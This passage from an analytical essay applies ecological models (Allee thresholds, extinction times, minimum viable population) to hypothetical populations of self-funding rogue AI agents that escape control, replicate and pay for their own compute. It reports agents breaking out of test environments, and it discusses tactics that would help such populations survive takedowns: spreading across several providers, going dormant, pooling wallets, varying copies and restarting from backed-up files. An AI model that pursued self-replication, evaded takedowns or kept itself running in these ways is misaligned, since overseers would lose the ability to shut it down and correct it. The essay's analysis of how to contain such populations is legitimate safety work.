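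Ånestrand expects growth to slow at "saturation", the point where various bottlenecks make further increases difficult, but the population in his scenario has not reached it by November 2026. In a comment on the forecast, he explained that the stolen model most rogue AIs later run on is too large for the population to exceed a few million. This equilibrium works through costs, because more agents competing for a limited supply of suitable computers raise *c*, which shrinks margins just as a fall in *A/N* would. The limit is much higher than the one demand might impose, since a million invented agents would need $13 million of paid work every day.

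Public evidence from late 2026 does not support the forecast so far. The best-known rogue agents were OpenAI test agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to researchers cited in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026), they also reached at least 12 more websites. The agents were not a self-funding population, because their models stayed on OpenAI's computers and they did not copy their weights or try to buy computing elsewhere. Perrigo described an AI escape as something that "could be on the horizon". In October, Sourbut (2026) wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI agents had already broken out of their test environments and into other people's systems, but that full escape remained hypothetical.

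The forecast may be early rather than wrong, since its first wave depended on the release of a particular kind of model. The lack of public evidence is also a stronger reason to doubt a large population than a small one. Eight agents that together sell $100 of work a day could easily go unnoticed, whereas people would almost certainly notice the situation in Ånestrand's scenario, where governments are already assembling teams to track down rogue AIs by the time there are 100,000.

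## Testing for a size below which the population shrinks

Losing some agents can leave the survivors worse off, although in all the calculations so far it either raised their income or left it unchanged. Suppose the invented agents can each earn up to $13.60 a day, which leaves at most $3.60 after their own running costs. They share a service that costs $12 a day however many of them use it. With 76 agents, each pays 16 cents. With ten, each pays $1.20, and with three, each pays $4, which is more than it has left.

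Ecologists call this an **Allee effect**, a fall in growth per member as a population gets smaller. The name comes from Warder Clyde Allee, who published an experiment on goldfish with E. S. Bowen in 1932. As Allee recounts in *The Social Life of Animals* (1938), in each trial they put ten goldfish together in a litre of water containing poisonous colloidal silver, and ten more alone in a litre each at the same concentration. Over seven trials, the grouped fish survived an average of 507 minutes and the isolated fish 182. The fish secreted slime that made much of the silver less toxic, so the group shared a dose that would easily have killed any one of them. When ten fish got ten times as much silver, most or all of the protection disappeared.

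When agents split a fixed cost, each agent's share rises as their number falls. In a group of 76, charging each agent a fee of 16 cents would have almost the same effect as splitting the $12 service, but a lone agent would still pay only 16 cents instead of the full $12.

### Weak and strong effects

*Demographic stochasticity and extinction in populations with Allee effect* (Méndez, Assaf and colleagues, 2018) describes two forms of the Allee effect. In the weak form, growth per member is slow at low numbers but stays positive. In the strong form, it turns negative below a threshold, and a population smaller than that tends to die out. A shared bill of less than 60 cents a day would cause only a weak effect, because a lone agent could pay all of it and still earn the $3 replacement margin. A $12 bill causes a strong effect. Allee describes a strong effect in bacteria grown on a medium containing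 a poisonous dye, where single bacteria failed to grow and growth was steady only when thirty or more started together.

A larger population can benefit its members in one way without growing faster per member. In 1999 Stephens, Sutherland and Freckleton distinguished a component Allee effect, in which a larger population improves one part of an individual's prospects, from a demographic Allee effect, in which it improves growth per member overall. When a group that shares the $12 bill goes from 76 agents to 77, each agent saves a fifth of a cent on the bill but loses 17 cents of income to crowding. The saving is a component effect, but growth per agent falls.

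Demographic Allee effects may be less common than component ones. Brian Dennis's *Allee effects in stochastic populations* (2002) describes mounting evidence that Allee effects are widespread. But a study by Stephen Gregory and colleagues, described in ConservationBytes' *The elusive Allee effect* (2010), looked for demographic effects in many species and found only limited evidence of them. Similarly, a population of agents that help one another may have no size below which it shrinks.

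### A threshold and an equilibrium

Let *F* be the shared daily bill and *N* the number of agents. While there is enough work for everyone, each agent earns $13.60, pays $10 to run and *F/N* towards the bill, and needs $3 to replace itself. The group therefore grows only if

*13.60 − 10 − F/N > 3, or N > F/0.60.*

If the agents share a bill of $12 a day, the population shrinks when it has fewer than 20 agents. A population of ten would shrink even though each agent would still make a profit of $2.40 a day.

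Crowding sets an upper limit as before. The $1,000 that customers spend each day must now cover the shared bill as well as $13 per agent, so growth stops at

*N = (1,000 − F)/13,*

or 76 agents. Between 20 and 76 the group tends to grow, and outside that range it shrinks.

| Shared bill per day | Shrinks below | Settles near | Mean time to extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | no threshold | 77 | 440,000 years |
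| $12 | 20 | 76 | 590 years |
| $24 | 40 | 75 | 35 years |
| $36 | 60 | 74 | 11 years |
| $45 | any size | no equilibrium | 7 years |

The extinction times come from the same birth–death calculation used in the previous section. The calculation starts from the equilibrium, or from 77 agents in the last row, and leaves out bankruptcy, which would shorten the times.

As the daily cost rises, the threshold rises much faster than the equilibrium falls. The two meet at between 73 and 74 agents when the cost is about $44 a day, and above that cost every population tends to die out. A small rise in cost can therefore end a group that looks stable. If the cost went up from $40 to $46 a day, each of 74 agents would pay only eight cents more a day, but the group would no longer have an equilibrium.

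The population's decline would be hard to see at first. If the bill jumped from nothing to $50 a day, 77 agents would fall, on average, to about 70 after one year, 57 after three and 28 after five. The number of agents in this market normally varies by about seven either way, so the first year's loss would look like chance. Partly reversing the increase might not save the population. If the bill came down to $36 when 50 agents were left, there would still be fewer than the 60 needed at that price to keep the population from shrinking.

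Chance makes a shared bill dangerous well below $44. The mean time to extinction is 11 years with a $36 bill and 7 years with a $45 bill, although a calculation based only on averages shows the first group as stable and the second as dying out. Even the $12 bill, which lowers the equilibrium by only one agent, cuts the mean time to extinction by a factor of more than 700. A group that falls to ten agents usually recovers without the bill but dies out in most cases with it.

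In other models, the number of members falls further before the equilibrium vanishes. Méndez and colleagues trace the oldest model of a threshold to the mathematician Vito Volterra. In his equation,

*dN/dt = −a₁N + a₂N² − a₃N³,*

*a*₁ is the rate at which deaths exceed births when members are too few to help one another, *a*₂ measures the benefit of company and *a*₃ the harm from crowding. The threshold and the equilibrium are

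*N = [a₂ ± √(a₂² − 4a₁a₃)] / 2a₃.*

As *a*₁ rises, the square root shrinks to zero and the two points meet. By then the equilibrium is half what it was when *a*₁ was zero, so an observer would have some warning. The agents' equilibrium, by contrast, barely moves, because their income abruptly stops rising once there is work for everyone. Real customers would probably divide their work less neatly, and the number of agents might then fall further before the collapse.

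### Takedowns as a shared cost

Some takedowns have the same effect as a shared bill. Suppose a platform's fraud team has time to close one extra account every 50 days, however many agents there are. Replacing each closed agent costs the group $600, or $12 a day, so the threshold is again 20 agents. If the team closes an account every 14 days, the threshold is 71 and the equilibrium is 74. If it closes one every 13 days, no group can earn enough to replace the agents it loses. *Effect of Harvest on MTE Calculated by Single Step Process* (2019) reports a related result, that harvesting a population can turn a weak Allee effect into a strong one.

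If takedowns instead remove a fixed percentage of agents, they don't create a threshold by themselves, but they can raise an existing one. With the $12 bill, raising account loss from 0.5% to 0.55% a day doubles the threshold from 20 agents to 40, while the equilibrium falls only from 76 to 74. At just over 0.57%, both disappear and a group of any size shrinks. Without the bill, the group could withstand a loss of 0.6% a day.

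### How chance blurs the threshold

If the threshold is 20 agents, a group of 19 might survive and a group of 21 could easily die out. In the seminar abstract *What Minimal Numbers Are Necessary for a Species to Maintain Itself*, Dennis considers the chance that a population reaches some upper size before it falls to some lower one. Plotted against the starting number, this chance has an inflection point at the threshold, where the curve stops getting steeper and begins to level off. Dennis reports that this holds whether the population fluctuates because of individual luck or changes in the environment.

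For a birth–death process, one can see why in a few steps. Let *h*ₙ be the chance of success with *n* agents, and let λₙ and μₙ again be the group's rates of gain and loss. Then *h*ₙ is the average of *h*ₙ₊₁ and *h*ₙ₋₁, weighted by λₙ and μₙ. Rearranging gives

*hₙ₊₁ − hₙ = (μₙ/λₙ) × (hₙ − hₙ₋₁).*

Below the threshold, losses outpace gains, so each additional founder improves the group's chances by more than the last one did. The improvement shrinks with each founder above the threshold, so adding one helps most at the threshold.

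The table shows the chance that a group reaches its equilibrium, first without a shared bill and then with one of $12 a day. With the bill, a group counts as having failed once only three agents are left, because their earnings can't cover it.

| Founders | No shared bill | $12 shared bill |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 84% | 4% |
| 20 | 97% | 36% |
| 30 | 99.6% | 70% |
| 40 | 99.9% | 89% |

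A group that starts exactly at the threshold has a 36% chance of surviving here. A group needs about 24 founders for an even chance. For a 95% chance it needs 47, compared with 17 when there is no bill.

The first column of percentages has no inflection point, because every extra founder adds less than the one before. Dennis likewise says that demographic noise, the chance differences between individual fates, makes small populations more likely to die out but doesn't create a threshold on its own. Méndez and colleagues mention a disagreement over whether such noise should count as a cause of the Allee effect. Those who say it shouldn't argue that it doesn't make any individual less fit. The distinction matters in practice for agents, because a small group that suffers only from bad luck can try again with the same odds for each founder, while one below a threshold needs more founders at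 once or a smaller bill.

A threshold also changes the best way to release new agents. Meerson and Ovaskainen found that without one, separate arrivals help a population more than a single batch. With the $12 bill, a lone agent would lose $8.40 a day and run through its $300 in about five weeks. Fifty agents released together would have a 97% chance of reaching the equilibrium, but if they were split into five separate groups of ten, each with its own bill, the chance that at least one group succeeded would be about 20%.

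### Crawley and Tanaka's model of collaboration

Agents may also do better in large groups because they can work together. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, apply this idea to misaligned agents that obtain computing resources without permission and use them to run more agents. They describe the population by

*τ dN/dt = N(κp(N) − μ).*

In each period of length τ, the group makes one joint attempt to add members, which succeeds with probability *p(N)*. If the attempt succeeds, the group gains an average of κ new agents for each existing one. The group also loses a fraction μ of its members every period, so it grows when *p(N)* is greater than μ/κ. If the agents acted separately, each agent's chance of success would be the same in a group of any size, and there would be no threshold.

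To work out how success depends on numbers, Crawley and Tanaka treat each attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible steps. Searching one level deeper always resolves the same share of the cases that would otherwise fail, but it multiplies the work required. The chance of failure then falls as a power of the total work. They assume that this work is proportional to the number of agents, which gives

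*p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^−β,*

where *p*₀ is the success rate in a test with *N*₀ agents. They call β the "collaboration gain". Setting *p(N)* equal to μ/κ gives the critical population:

*critical N = N₀ × [(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β).*

In their example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time but need a 20% success rate to replace their losses. With β at 0.035, doubling the group to 32 raises the success rate only to about 12%. Reaching 20% takes nearly five doublings, which puts the critical population at 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would find that they couldn't sustain their numbers, although a population of 500 of the same agents could grow.

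The threshold is very sensitive to β. Doubling β to 0.07 lowers the threshold to about 86 agents, and halving β raises it to about 13,400. A small error in the measured success rate also changes the threshold substantially. If the true rate for 16 agents were 12%, the threshold would be 244, and if it were 8%, the threshold would be 868. Distinguishing 10% from 12% would take about 900 trials with 16 agents each.

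No one has measured β for the task in the model. Crawley and Tanaka compare their curve with results that OpenAI published for one, four and 16 agents on two other tasks. Fitted values of β range from 0.025 to 0.069 on a software-security test and from 0.113 to 0.328 on a test of difficult web searches, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. In the example, the security values give thresholds from about 1,780 agents down to 88, and the search values give thresholds from 45 down to 23. They note that many other curves would fit three points and give very different predictions for larger groups. They treat the fits only as a consistency check and don't say whether any existing population is near a threshold.

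Crawley and Tanaka's practical conclusion is modest and better supported than any of these numbers. They recommend that laboratories increase group sizes gradually in controlled conditions, measure how capability changes, and, because more capable agents reach the threshold in smaller groups, estimate it again for each new generation of models. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results on security tasks cover groups of at most 16.

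### Money, scarcity and luck

Crawley and Tanaka's largest omission, for self-funding agents, is money. They count agents that exhaust their computing budgets only as part of a fixed loss rate, so a failed attempt doesn't reduce what the group can spend on the next one. At $10 a day each, 463 agents would cost $4,630 a day to run, and at the threshold four attempts in five would fail. A group with thin margins might run out of money before its first success.

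Their main model also assumes that usable computing never runs short, so a population above the threshold keeps growing and has no upper equilibrium. In an appendix, they consider groups so large that members get in one another's way. With one illustrative group of settings, a population grows only if it has between about 761 and 2,610 agents, and it would settle near the upper figure. If surplus agents can avoid this congestion by staying idle or forming separate groups, capability levels off instead of falling. The same settings then give a threshold of about 550 agents and no upper limit.

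The equation follows averages, so it leaves out extinction by chance. It also leaves out a greater problem, which is that the whole group depends on the same attempt, so its luck doesn't average out as numbers rise. Suppose a success doubles the group before losses and 20% of members disappear each period, which fits the required success rate of 20%. In a typical run of five periods at the threshold, the group shrinks by 20% four times and grows by 80% once. This leaves it at 0.8⁴ × 1.8, or about 74%, of its starting size, although its average growth is zero. Typical growth would be positive only if the success rate were above about 27.5%, which raises the critical population from 463 to about 7,800. If the gains and losses in each period were a tenth as large, the critical population would be about 615.

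*Pushed beyond the brink* (2014) gives the general rule that a population's persistence in a fluctuating environment depends on the geometric mean of its growth at low numbers, because growth multiplies from one period to the next. Fluctuations alone can turn a weak Allee effect, where small populations grow more slowly, into a strong one, where populations below a certain size shrink.

### When larger groups attract attention

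Larger groups may also be easier to detect. Copies that run the same code may share habits that a platform can learn to recognise, so each extra copy could slightly increase the risk to the others. Crawley and Tanaka keep the loss rate constant and leave this possibility for later work.

Suppose each agent adds 0.001 percentage points to everyone's daily rate of account loss. With 72 agents, the rate would be about 0.57% instead of 0.5%. If the agents share no bill, the extra losses create no threshold and lower the equilibrium only from 77 agents to 74. If they also share the $12 bill, the population can grow only when it is between 28 and 72 agents, instead of between 20 and 76. The largest bill that any group can sustain falls from $44 a day to $15. There might be no size at which a group is large enough to pay its bills and small enough to avoid attention.

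### Looking for a threshold in the accounts

Finding a threshold from profit records alone is slow. When ten agents share the $12 bill, their margin is 60 cents a day below the replacement margin. Detecting that gap would take about 250 days, and by then the group would probably have shrunk to about seven.

Itemised costs give a faster answer, because one can check whether each bill would fall if half the agents disappeared. Bills for model use and separate servers would fall. A shared subscription might not, and human help could go either way. For example, an hour of help a week costs $4.29 a day. If one hour is enough for the whole group, the threshold is about seven agents. If every agent needs its own hour, each one loses 69 cents a day, and the group can't last at any size.

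## Adding shared shocks and setting a minimum viable population

The estimate that the 77 agents in the $1,000 market will last 440,000 years on average assumes that they lose their accounts independently. Suppose instead that each agent still has a 0.5% chance of losing its account on any day, but 2% of that risk comes from an event that closes every account at once. Such an event happens once in 10,000 days on average, so the population's mean time to extinction falls to about 27 years. The average agent lasts as long as before, and the agents' accounts would look no different until the event happened.

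### Bans, price rises and frozen payments

In May 2026 an attacker got into 14 wallets on Bankr, a cryptocurrency platform that uses AI. MetaTrader's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reproduces a post from 19 May in which Bankr said that it had temporarily locked things down and would repay all lost money. The lockdown stopped every swap, transfer and token launch on the platform, so it affected all users at once. An agent that kept its money there couldn't use it to pay for a server, even if the attacker hadn't got into its wallet.

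Payment routes can also close for longer. OECD's *Boltz Suspends Bitcoin Swap Services After AI-Assisted Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that Boltz, a bitcoin swap service, suspended swaps indefinitely in August 2026 because attackers using AI were finding weaknesses faster than Boltz could fix them. Customers' money stayed safe, but an agent that earned bitcoin and relied on Boltz would have needed another way to convert it into whatever its host accepted.

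The length of a stoppage matters a great deal when agents are copies of one another. If every agent holds $300 and spends $10 a day, 25 days without income would leave each with $50, but 35 days would bankrupt them all. Very short failures do little harm. OpenAI (2026) reported a 20-minute fault in February that cut successful ChatGPT requests by about 35% at its worst. An agent earning $10 a day would lose at most 14 cents in that time.

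A price rise can turn a growing population of agents into a shrinking one even if every account stays open. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their flat-rate Claude plans to run outside agent software such as OpenClaw, an open-source framework. The Next Web (2026) reported that thousands of users faced costs up to 50 times higher. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) adds that Anthropic softened the change with a one-time credit worth a month's subscription. One heavy user, writing in Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw*, put the new cost of his agent at $25 to $50 a day.

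At those prices, an agent that could earn at most $13.60 a day would use up a $300 reserve in 8 to 26 days. Anthropic later reversed part of the change. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported in mid-May that subscribers would get a monthly credit for outside agent tools, but this came about 40 days after the cut-off, too late for such an agent. The shock did not affect agents that already paid for their models by the token, so the agents most at risk were those whose low costs depended on a subsidy.

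Much smaller rises would stop a population with thin margins from growing. At $13.60 a day, the invented agent earns only 60 cents more than it needs to replace itself. A 6% rise in its running cost removes that surplus, and if all the agents use the same model, they all lose it on the same day.

Agents can also create a shared risk by pooling their money. The daimon network was a group of 38 registered agents that woke every half hour to act and trade. *Network Post-Mortem* (thoth, 2026), signed by one of the agents, reports that somebody drained 1.365 ether from the network on 28 February, after which most of the human operators stopped running their agents. This is weak evidence about the effect of the theft, because the account is uncorroborated and bears the same date as the theft. The account also records that the original agent had already been inactive for a week. It does show a shared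 risk other than the pooled money, since each agent needed a person willing to keep paying, and the same bad news reached all those people together.

### Average logarithmic growth

A population that loses 90% of its members has to grow tenfold to recover. Growth and loss both multiply the population, so the natural way to compare them is with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. If a population grows at a daily rate *r* between shocks, shocks arrive *f* times a day on average, and a share *s* of the agents survives each one, then

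*long-run growth = r − f × ln(1/s).*

For a 90% shock, *s* is 0.1 and ln(1/*s*) is 2.30. The agents with a margin of $3.60 make copies at 0.6% a day and lose accounts at 0.5%, so they grow at 0.1% a day and need 2,303 days to grow tenfold. One such shock every 6.3 years therefore cancels all their growth. At a growth rate of 1% a day, which requires a margin of $9, they can recover from one shock every 230 days.

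| Growth between shocks | Margin | 50% shocks that cancel it | 90% shocks that cancel it | 99% shocks that cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a day | $3.60 | one every 1.9 years | one every 6.3 years | one every 12.6 years |
| 0.5% a day | $6.00 | one every 139 days | one every 1.3 years | one every 2.5 years |
| 1% a day | $9.00 | one every 69 days | one every 230 days | one every 1.3 years |

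If shocks come more often than this, long-run growth is negative and extinction is certain. *Extinction and exponential growth in random environments* (Keiding, 1974) describes the matching result for branching processes whose conditions change at random. Such a population is certain to die out if the average logarithm of the number of successors per member is below zero.

The average population size is misleading here, as it was for groups that depend on one joint attempt. The textbook chapter *Conservation of small populations* notes that a population can grow exponentially on average and still not persist. A few very lucky populations can keep the average high while nearly all the others die out.

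Shared shocks therefore raise the replacement margin. An agent must now earn

*K × [δ + f × ln(1/s)].*

This comes to $4.89 a day for the invented agent, instead of $3, with a 90% shock every two years on average. A developer who measured account losses in a year without a shock would get $3 and might conclude that agents earning $3.60 a day were safe.

### Eight survivors

A 90% shock would leave about eight of the 77 agents. At a margin of $3.60, each survivor's lineage dies out with a probability of five in six, so all eight lineages die out about 23% of the time. *Markov branching processes with disasters* (2018) studies global events that each member survives or not independently, so the number of survivors also depends on chance. If each of the 77 agents has a separate 10% chance of surviving, the risk of extinction rises to 27%, because sometimes only four or five are left.

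A shared bill makes recovery much less likely. With the $12 service from the previous section, eight agents are far below the threshold of 20 and would recover less than 4% of the time. Higher possible earnings would help as much as the bill hurts. If each survivor could earn $20 a day once the others had gone, the group would die out less than 1% of the time and would return to 50 agents in about five months. At $13.60 a day, that would take more than six years.

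Even rare shocks make a population of 77 agents much less safe than it appears without them. Suppose a 90% shock comes once in 50 years on average, and the survivors always have time to recover fully or die out before the next one. With a 23% risk of extinction each time, the population would last about four shocks, or 215 years, which is about 2,000 times shorter than the estimate without shocks.

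### Lande's comparison of the three kinds of chance

Lande (1993), in *Risks of Population Extinction from Demographic and Environmental Stochasticity and Random Catastrophes*, calculated how much a larger population protects against different dangers. In his model, a population grows at a constant average rate until it reaches a ceiling, *C*. He considered demographic noise; environmental variation, which is a continual series of small or moderate changes that affect everyone, such as fluctuating prices; and catastrophes, which are rare and large.

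| Danger | How the mean time to extinction rises with the ceiling, if long-run growth is positive |
|---|---|
| Demographic noise | almost exponentially, in proportion to e^(*aC*)/*C* |
| Environmental variation | as a power of the ceiling, *C*^*c* |
| Catastrophes | as a power of the ceiling, with an exponent that depends on growth and on the size and frequency of catastrophes |

Here *a* is twice the growth rate divided by the variance in individual fortunes, and *c* is twice the growth rate divided by the variance of the environment, minus one. If long-run growth is negative, the mean time to extinction rises only with the logarithm of the ceiling, whatever the source of risk.

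The results for catastrophes depend on how many shocks it takes to make a population small enough for individual bad luck to wipe it out. One 90% shock reduces 770 agents to 77, which are still in little danger from bad luck, but a second shock before they recover leaves about eight. It takes three shocks in quick succession to reduce 7,700 agents to the same number. Each tenfold increase in population size therefore requires one more shock, which multiplies the mean time to extinction by a roughly constant factor.

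Suppose a large group grows at 0.1% a day and occasional shocks kill 90% of its agents. By Lande's equation, having ten times as many agents multiplies the mean time to extinction by about seven if the shocks come every 20 years on average, and by 2.4 if they come every ten years. If they come every five years, long-run growth is negative, and having ten times as many agents adds only about 24 years. With demographic noise alone, raising the equilibrium from eight agents to 77 multiplied the mean time to extinction by about 59,000.

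Ordinary variation in prices and demand can have a similar effect without any catastrophe. Agents that grow at 0.1% a day grow at about 37% a year. In Lande's model, long-run growth is this rate minus half the variance of the yearly growth rate. If the yearly rate has a standard deviation of 60 percentage points, doubling the ceiling only doubles the mean time to extinction. If the standard deviation is 85 points, long-run growth is zero.

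Lande wrote partly to correct earlier researchers who thought that only extremely large populations were likely to last long in a variable environment. Some of their calculations had assumed negative long-run growth, and he noted that few species would exist today if that were generally true. He showed that a population of modest size can last a long time if its long-run growth is well above zero. For agents, this makes the profit margin more important than the number of agents. His catastrophe model treats growth between shocks as smooth, so it leaves out the individual bad luck that threatens eight survivors and describes a population of thousands better than one of 77.

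### Minimum viable population

Conservationists have often wanted a single number that marks a population as safe. Shaffer (1981) defined a **minimum viable population** as the smallest isolated population with a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 years, allowing for individual luck, changes in the environment, genetic effects and natural catastrophes. Flather, Hayward and colleagues (2011), in *Minimum viable populations*, report that he called the 99% and 1,000-year criteria tentative and arbitrary, because the acceptable risk is partly for society to decide. Later users of the concept usually chose a 95% chance of lasting 50 to 100 years.

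Traill, Bradshaw and Brook (2007), in *Minimum viable population size*, collected three decades of estimates covering 212 species. They adjusted every estimate to a 99% chance of lasting 40 generations, with inbreeding and catastrophes included, because the original studies had used different time spans, probabilities and models. The median was 4,169 individuals. They found no ecological trait that reliably predicted a species' minimum viable population and concluded that there were "no simple short-cuts to its derivation". A later review, Traill (2010), nevertheless argued that populations need at least 5,000 adults.

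Flather and colleagues object that the data don't support any universal number. Estimates for the grizzly bear alone ranged from 395 to 44,259, even after the adjustment. Among 52 species with more than one estimate, the highest was typically about 15 times the lowest. The adjustment assumes that a factor such as inbreeding has the same proportional effect on every population, which no theory supports, and its statistical model explained only about 6% of the variation. Including declining populations also raises the estimates. In a separate set of 1,198 populations, the median requirement fell from 1,181 to 355 when Flather and colleagues kept only the roughly stable ones.

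They do suspect that most species need thousands of individuals in several populations to last for a long time. But they object to using one threshold in place of a diagnosis, because a large population in steady decline will die out unless somebody removes the cause, while a small one that is growing may be fine. A US National Academies chapter on extinction risk states that "no sophisticated risk analysis is required" to know that populations that can't keep their growth positive will die out without help.

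The biological figures would be a poor guide to agents even if conservationists agreed on them. Inbreeding in animals brings together harmful versions of genes, so fewer young survive. Agents copy files instead of mating, so the hundredth copy can work as well as the first. Without inbreeding, a large part of the usual minimum population is unnecessary. In the adjustment by Traill and colleagues, including inbreeding multiplies the minimum by about 3.4, while including catastrophes multiplies it by only 1.5. Animals may also fail to find a mate or have too few of one sex, which can't happen to agents.

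*Genetics and Demography in Biological Conservation* argues that births and deaths are usually a more immediate concern than genetics, even for wild populations. For agents, the main danger of too little variety is that a single flaw, or one trick that works on the shared code, can affect every copy. This danger belongs in the calculation as a shared shock.

### Calculating a minimum for agents

It is more sensible to define a minimum viable population for agents over one or two years than over forty generations. Forty generations of the invented agent would take about 22 years, and model prices, platforms and the agents themselves would change completely in that time.

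1. Choose a time span and an acceptable chance of survival before looking at any results.
2. Simulate the group day by day. Give each agent its own income and risk of account loss, and let shared shocks strike the whole group at random. Start a copy whenever the money for one is available.
3. Repeat the simulation thousands of times for each starting number, and find the smallest number that survives often enough. With 10,000 runs, an extinction risk of 5% has a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points.
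4. Change the uncertain inputs, especially the margin and the frequency of shocks, and find the smallest number again.
5. Report the whole range, along with the assumptions that produced each end of it.

The table applies this to a 95% chance of lasting two years, using birth–death formulas instead of a simulation. Each agent has a separate 10% chance of surviving a shock. The figures leave out bankruptcy and assume there is enough work for every agent.

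| Margin | No shared shocks | A 90% shock every ten years on average | A 90% shock every five years on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.40 | 18 | about 70 | about 170 |
| $3.60 | 10 | about 30 | about 70 |
| $4.80 | 6 | about 14 | about 33 |

The minimum viable population is about 30 agents, but it could be anywhere from six to 170. The range is wide because no one knows how often shocks of this size occur, and a group's own history provides little evidence. Two years without a shock rule out only rates above 1.5 shocks a year, with 95% confidence. Ecologists have the same difficulty. In one set of 102 vertebrate populations that Flather and colleagues examined, half had been studied for less than two generations.

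The minimum viable population also depends heavily on the time span. At a margin of $2.40, a group is shrinking, yet 18 agents are enough to last two years if there are no shocks. A 95% chance of lasting 20 years would require about 22,000 agents, compared with 17 at a margin of $3.60. Calling a group "viable" without stating the period could therefore hide that it can't replace its losses.

Shocks also remove the apparent threshold for a safe population size. In simple models without catastrophes, expected survival time is short for small populations and rises steeply above a certain size, which seems a natural minimum. According to *Conservation of small populations*, this "shoulder" in the curve disappears when the model includes catastrophes. Any minimum then depends on how much extinction risk people decide to accept.

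Flather and colleagues think such models are more useful for comparing options than for setting targets. The table's inputs are invented, but it can still help compare options. For agents with a $3.60 margin that suffer a shock every five years, halving the frequency of shocks lowers the minimum viable population from 70 to 30, and raising the margin by $1.20 lowers it to 33. An outsider who wanted such a group to fail could compare higher prices with more frequent mass takedowns in the same way.

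### Sleeping through a shock

Some plants survive bad years as seeds in the soil. *A branching process model for dormancy and seed banks* (2020) extends branching processes to populations with active and dormant members in a randomly changing environment. Dormancy slows a population's growth in good times but helps it survive bad ones. An agent can make a similar tradeoff by pausing its work, but it usually still has to pay for its server.

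Suppose $2 of the invented agent's $10 daily cost is fixed. If customers can't pay anyone for a while, an agent that goes to sleep immediately can last 150 days on its $300, instead of 30. It can still lose its account while asleep. If 0.5% of the remaining agents lose their accounts each day, about 36 of 77 sleeping agents would be left after 150 days, with no new copies to replace the others. The rate may be lower for sleeping agents, because they do less that could attract a platform's attention.

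Automaton, the software for agents that pay for their own servers, has a form of this protection. Conway Research describes four "survival tiers" that depend on the agent's credit. When credit is low, the agent switches to a cheaper model, wakes less often and drops tasks that aren't essential. When credit is critical, it uses its model as little as possible and looks for any source of income, and when credit reaches zero, it stops.

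An agent that goes to sleep only when its credit runs low responds late to a shared shock. If the invented agent waited until it had $100 left, it would spend $200 in the first 20 days of a payment freeze and then last another 50, for a total of 70 days. It would last 150 days if it recognised at the start of the freeze that nobody could pay and went to sleep then. In an ordinary run of bad luck, however, switching to a cheaper model can lose an agent more income than it saves. Savings also don't help an agent that has lost access to every model it can use.

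### Several suppliers and several wallets

Using several suppliers reduces the damage from any one of them. Suppose every agent depends on one model provider, and a ban removes 90% of them while the rest switch in time. If the agents divide themselves equally between two such providers, each ban removes 45%, though bans come twice as often. The average number of agents lost is the same, but the effect on long-run growth is only about half as large. A population growing at 0.1% a day could therefore withstand a ban from each provider every 3.3 years, instead of one every 6.3 years from a single provider. Adding more providers helps much less. With ten, the effect on growth would be only about a fifth smaller than with two.

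A second provider helps most when a ban leaves no survivors among a provider's agents, because the group then loses half its members instead of going extinct. Otherwise, it may not be worth the expense. If supporting two providers added $50 to the cost of each copy and each provider banned the agents every ten years, the replacement margin would be $3.46 a day with two providers and $3.38 with one. With bans every two years, it would be $4.31 with two and $4.89 with one.

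Mathematical models show that dispersal can determine whether a population survives. In *Extinction time in growth models subject to binomial catastrophes* (2023), a colony gains members at a constant rate until a catastrophe, which each member has the same probability of surviving. If the survivors stay together, the colony is certain to die out eventually, because it grows no faster when it is large. If each survivor starts a new colony with its own independent catastrophes, the population can last forever, provided that a colony leaves more than one survivor on average. In *Growth Models Under Uniform Catastrophes* (2026), survivors can move only to a limited number of neighbouring sites, and that number helps determine whether the population can survive. Agents face a similar limit if only a few companies will host them.

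Suppliers that look separate may depend on each other. Railway, which hosts software for customers, used Google Cloud, Amazon's cloud and its own machines. The Stack's *Google Cloud goes rogue again* reports that when Google cut Railway off, the machines outside Google Cloud kept working, but users soon couldn't reach them. Railway's network got their locations from a system on Google Cloud, and once that system was cut off, the network had only a stored copy, which expired. Agents with different hosts could likewise share a payment service or a model reseller. Switching off one supplier at a time would show which agents stop without it.

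If each agent has its own wallet, a ban that removes 69 of 77 agents may leave $300 in each of the wallets of the removed agents, or $20,700 in all. If the eight survivors have the keys, they can use this money to start 34 new agents immediately, which reduces the risk of extinction from 23% to less than 0.1%. But when agents share keys, a thief who gets into any one of them could empty every wallet. Whether sharing keys is better therefore depends on whether bans or thefts are more common.

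### Adapting to the last shock

The calculations so far assume that each shock is as damaging as the one before, but agents may adapt so that later shocks do less damage. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on agents that spread by copying their own instruction files, notes that such agents can switch to any model and provider, and that changes to their files act as mutations. Agents whose changes help them spread will become more common. According to the essay, this should make agents better at surviving, within the limits of the models they use.

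Selection of this kind would be slow in a population with thin margins. If 10% of agents had a change that raised their daily growth rate by 0.1 percentage points, they would take about six years to become half the population. Deliberate changes can be much faster, since an agent that learns of a ban could edit its settings the same day and send the new version to the others.

A population that recovers from one shock by copying its survivors may be more exposed to the next, because copying restores its size but not its variety. Suppose 69 agents use one model provider and eight use another. If the first provider bans its 69 agents, the remaining eight are immune to a repeat of that ban. But as they rebuild the population, their copies will all use the second provider too, unless the survivors deliberately vary them. A ban by the second provider, which would originally have removed only eight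 agents, could then remove the whole population.

### Restarting after the last agent stops

Unlike the extinction of an animal species, the extinction of an agent population may not be final, because an agent's files can survive after it stops running. *Personality Self-Replicators* estimates that the text files that make an OpenClaw agent distinctive take up about 50 kilobytes, and the rest of the software is free to download. A copy could sit in a backup, an email or a public code repository for years at almost no cost.

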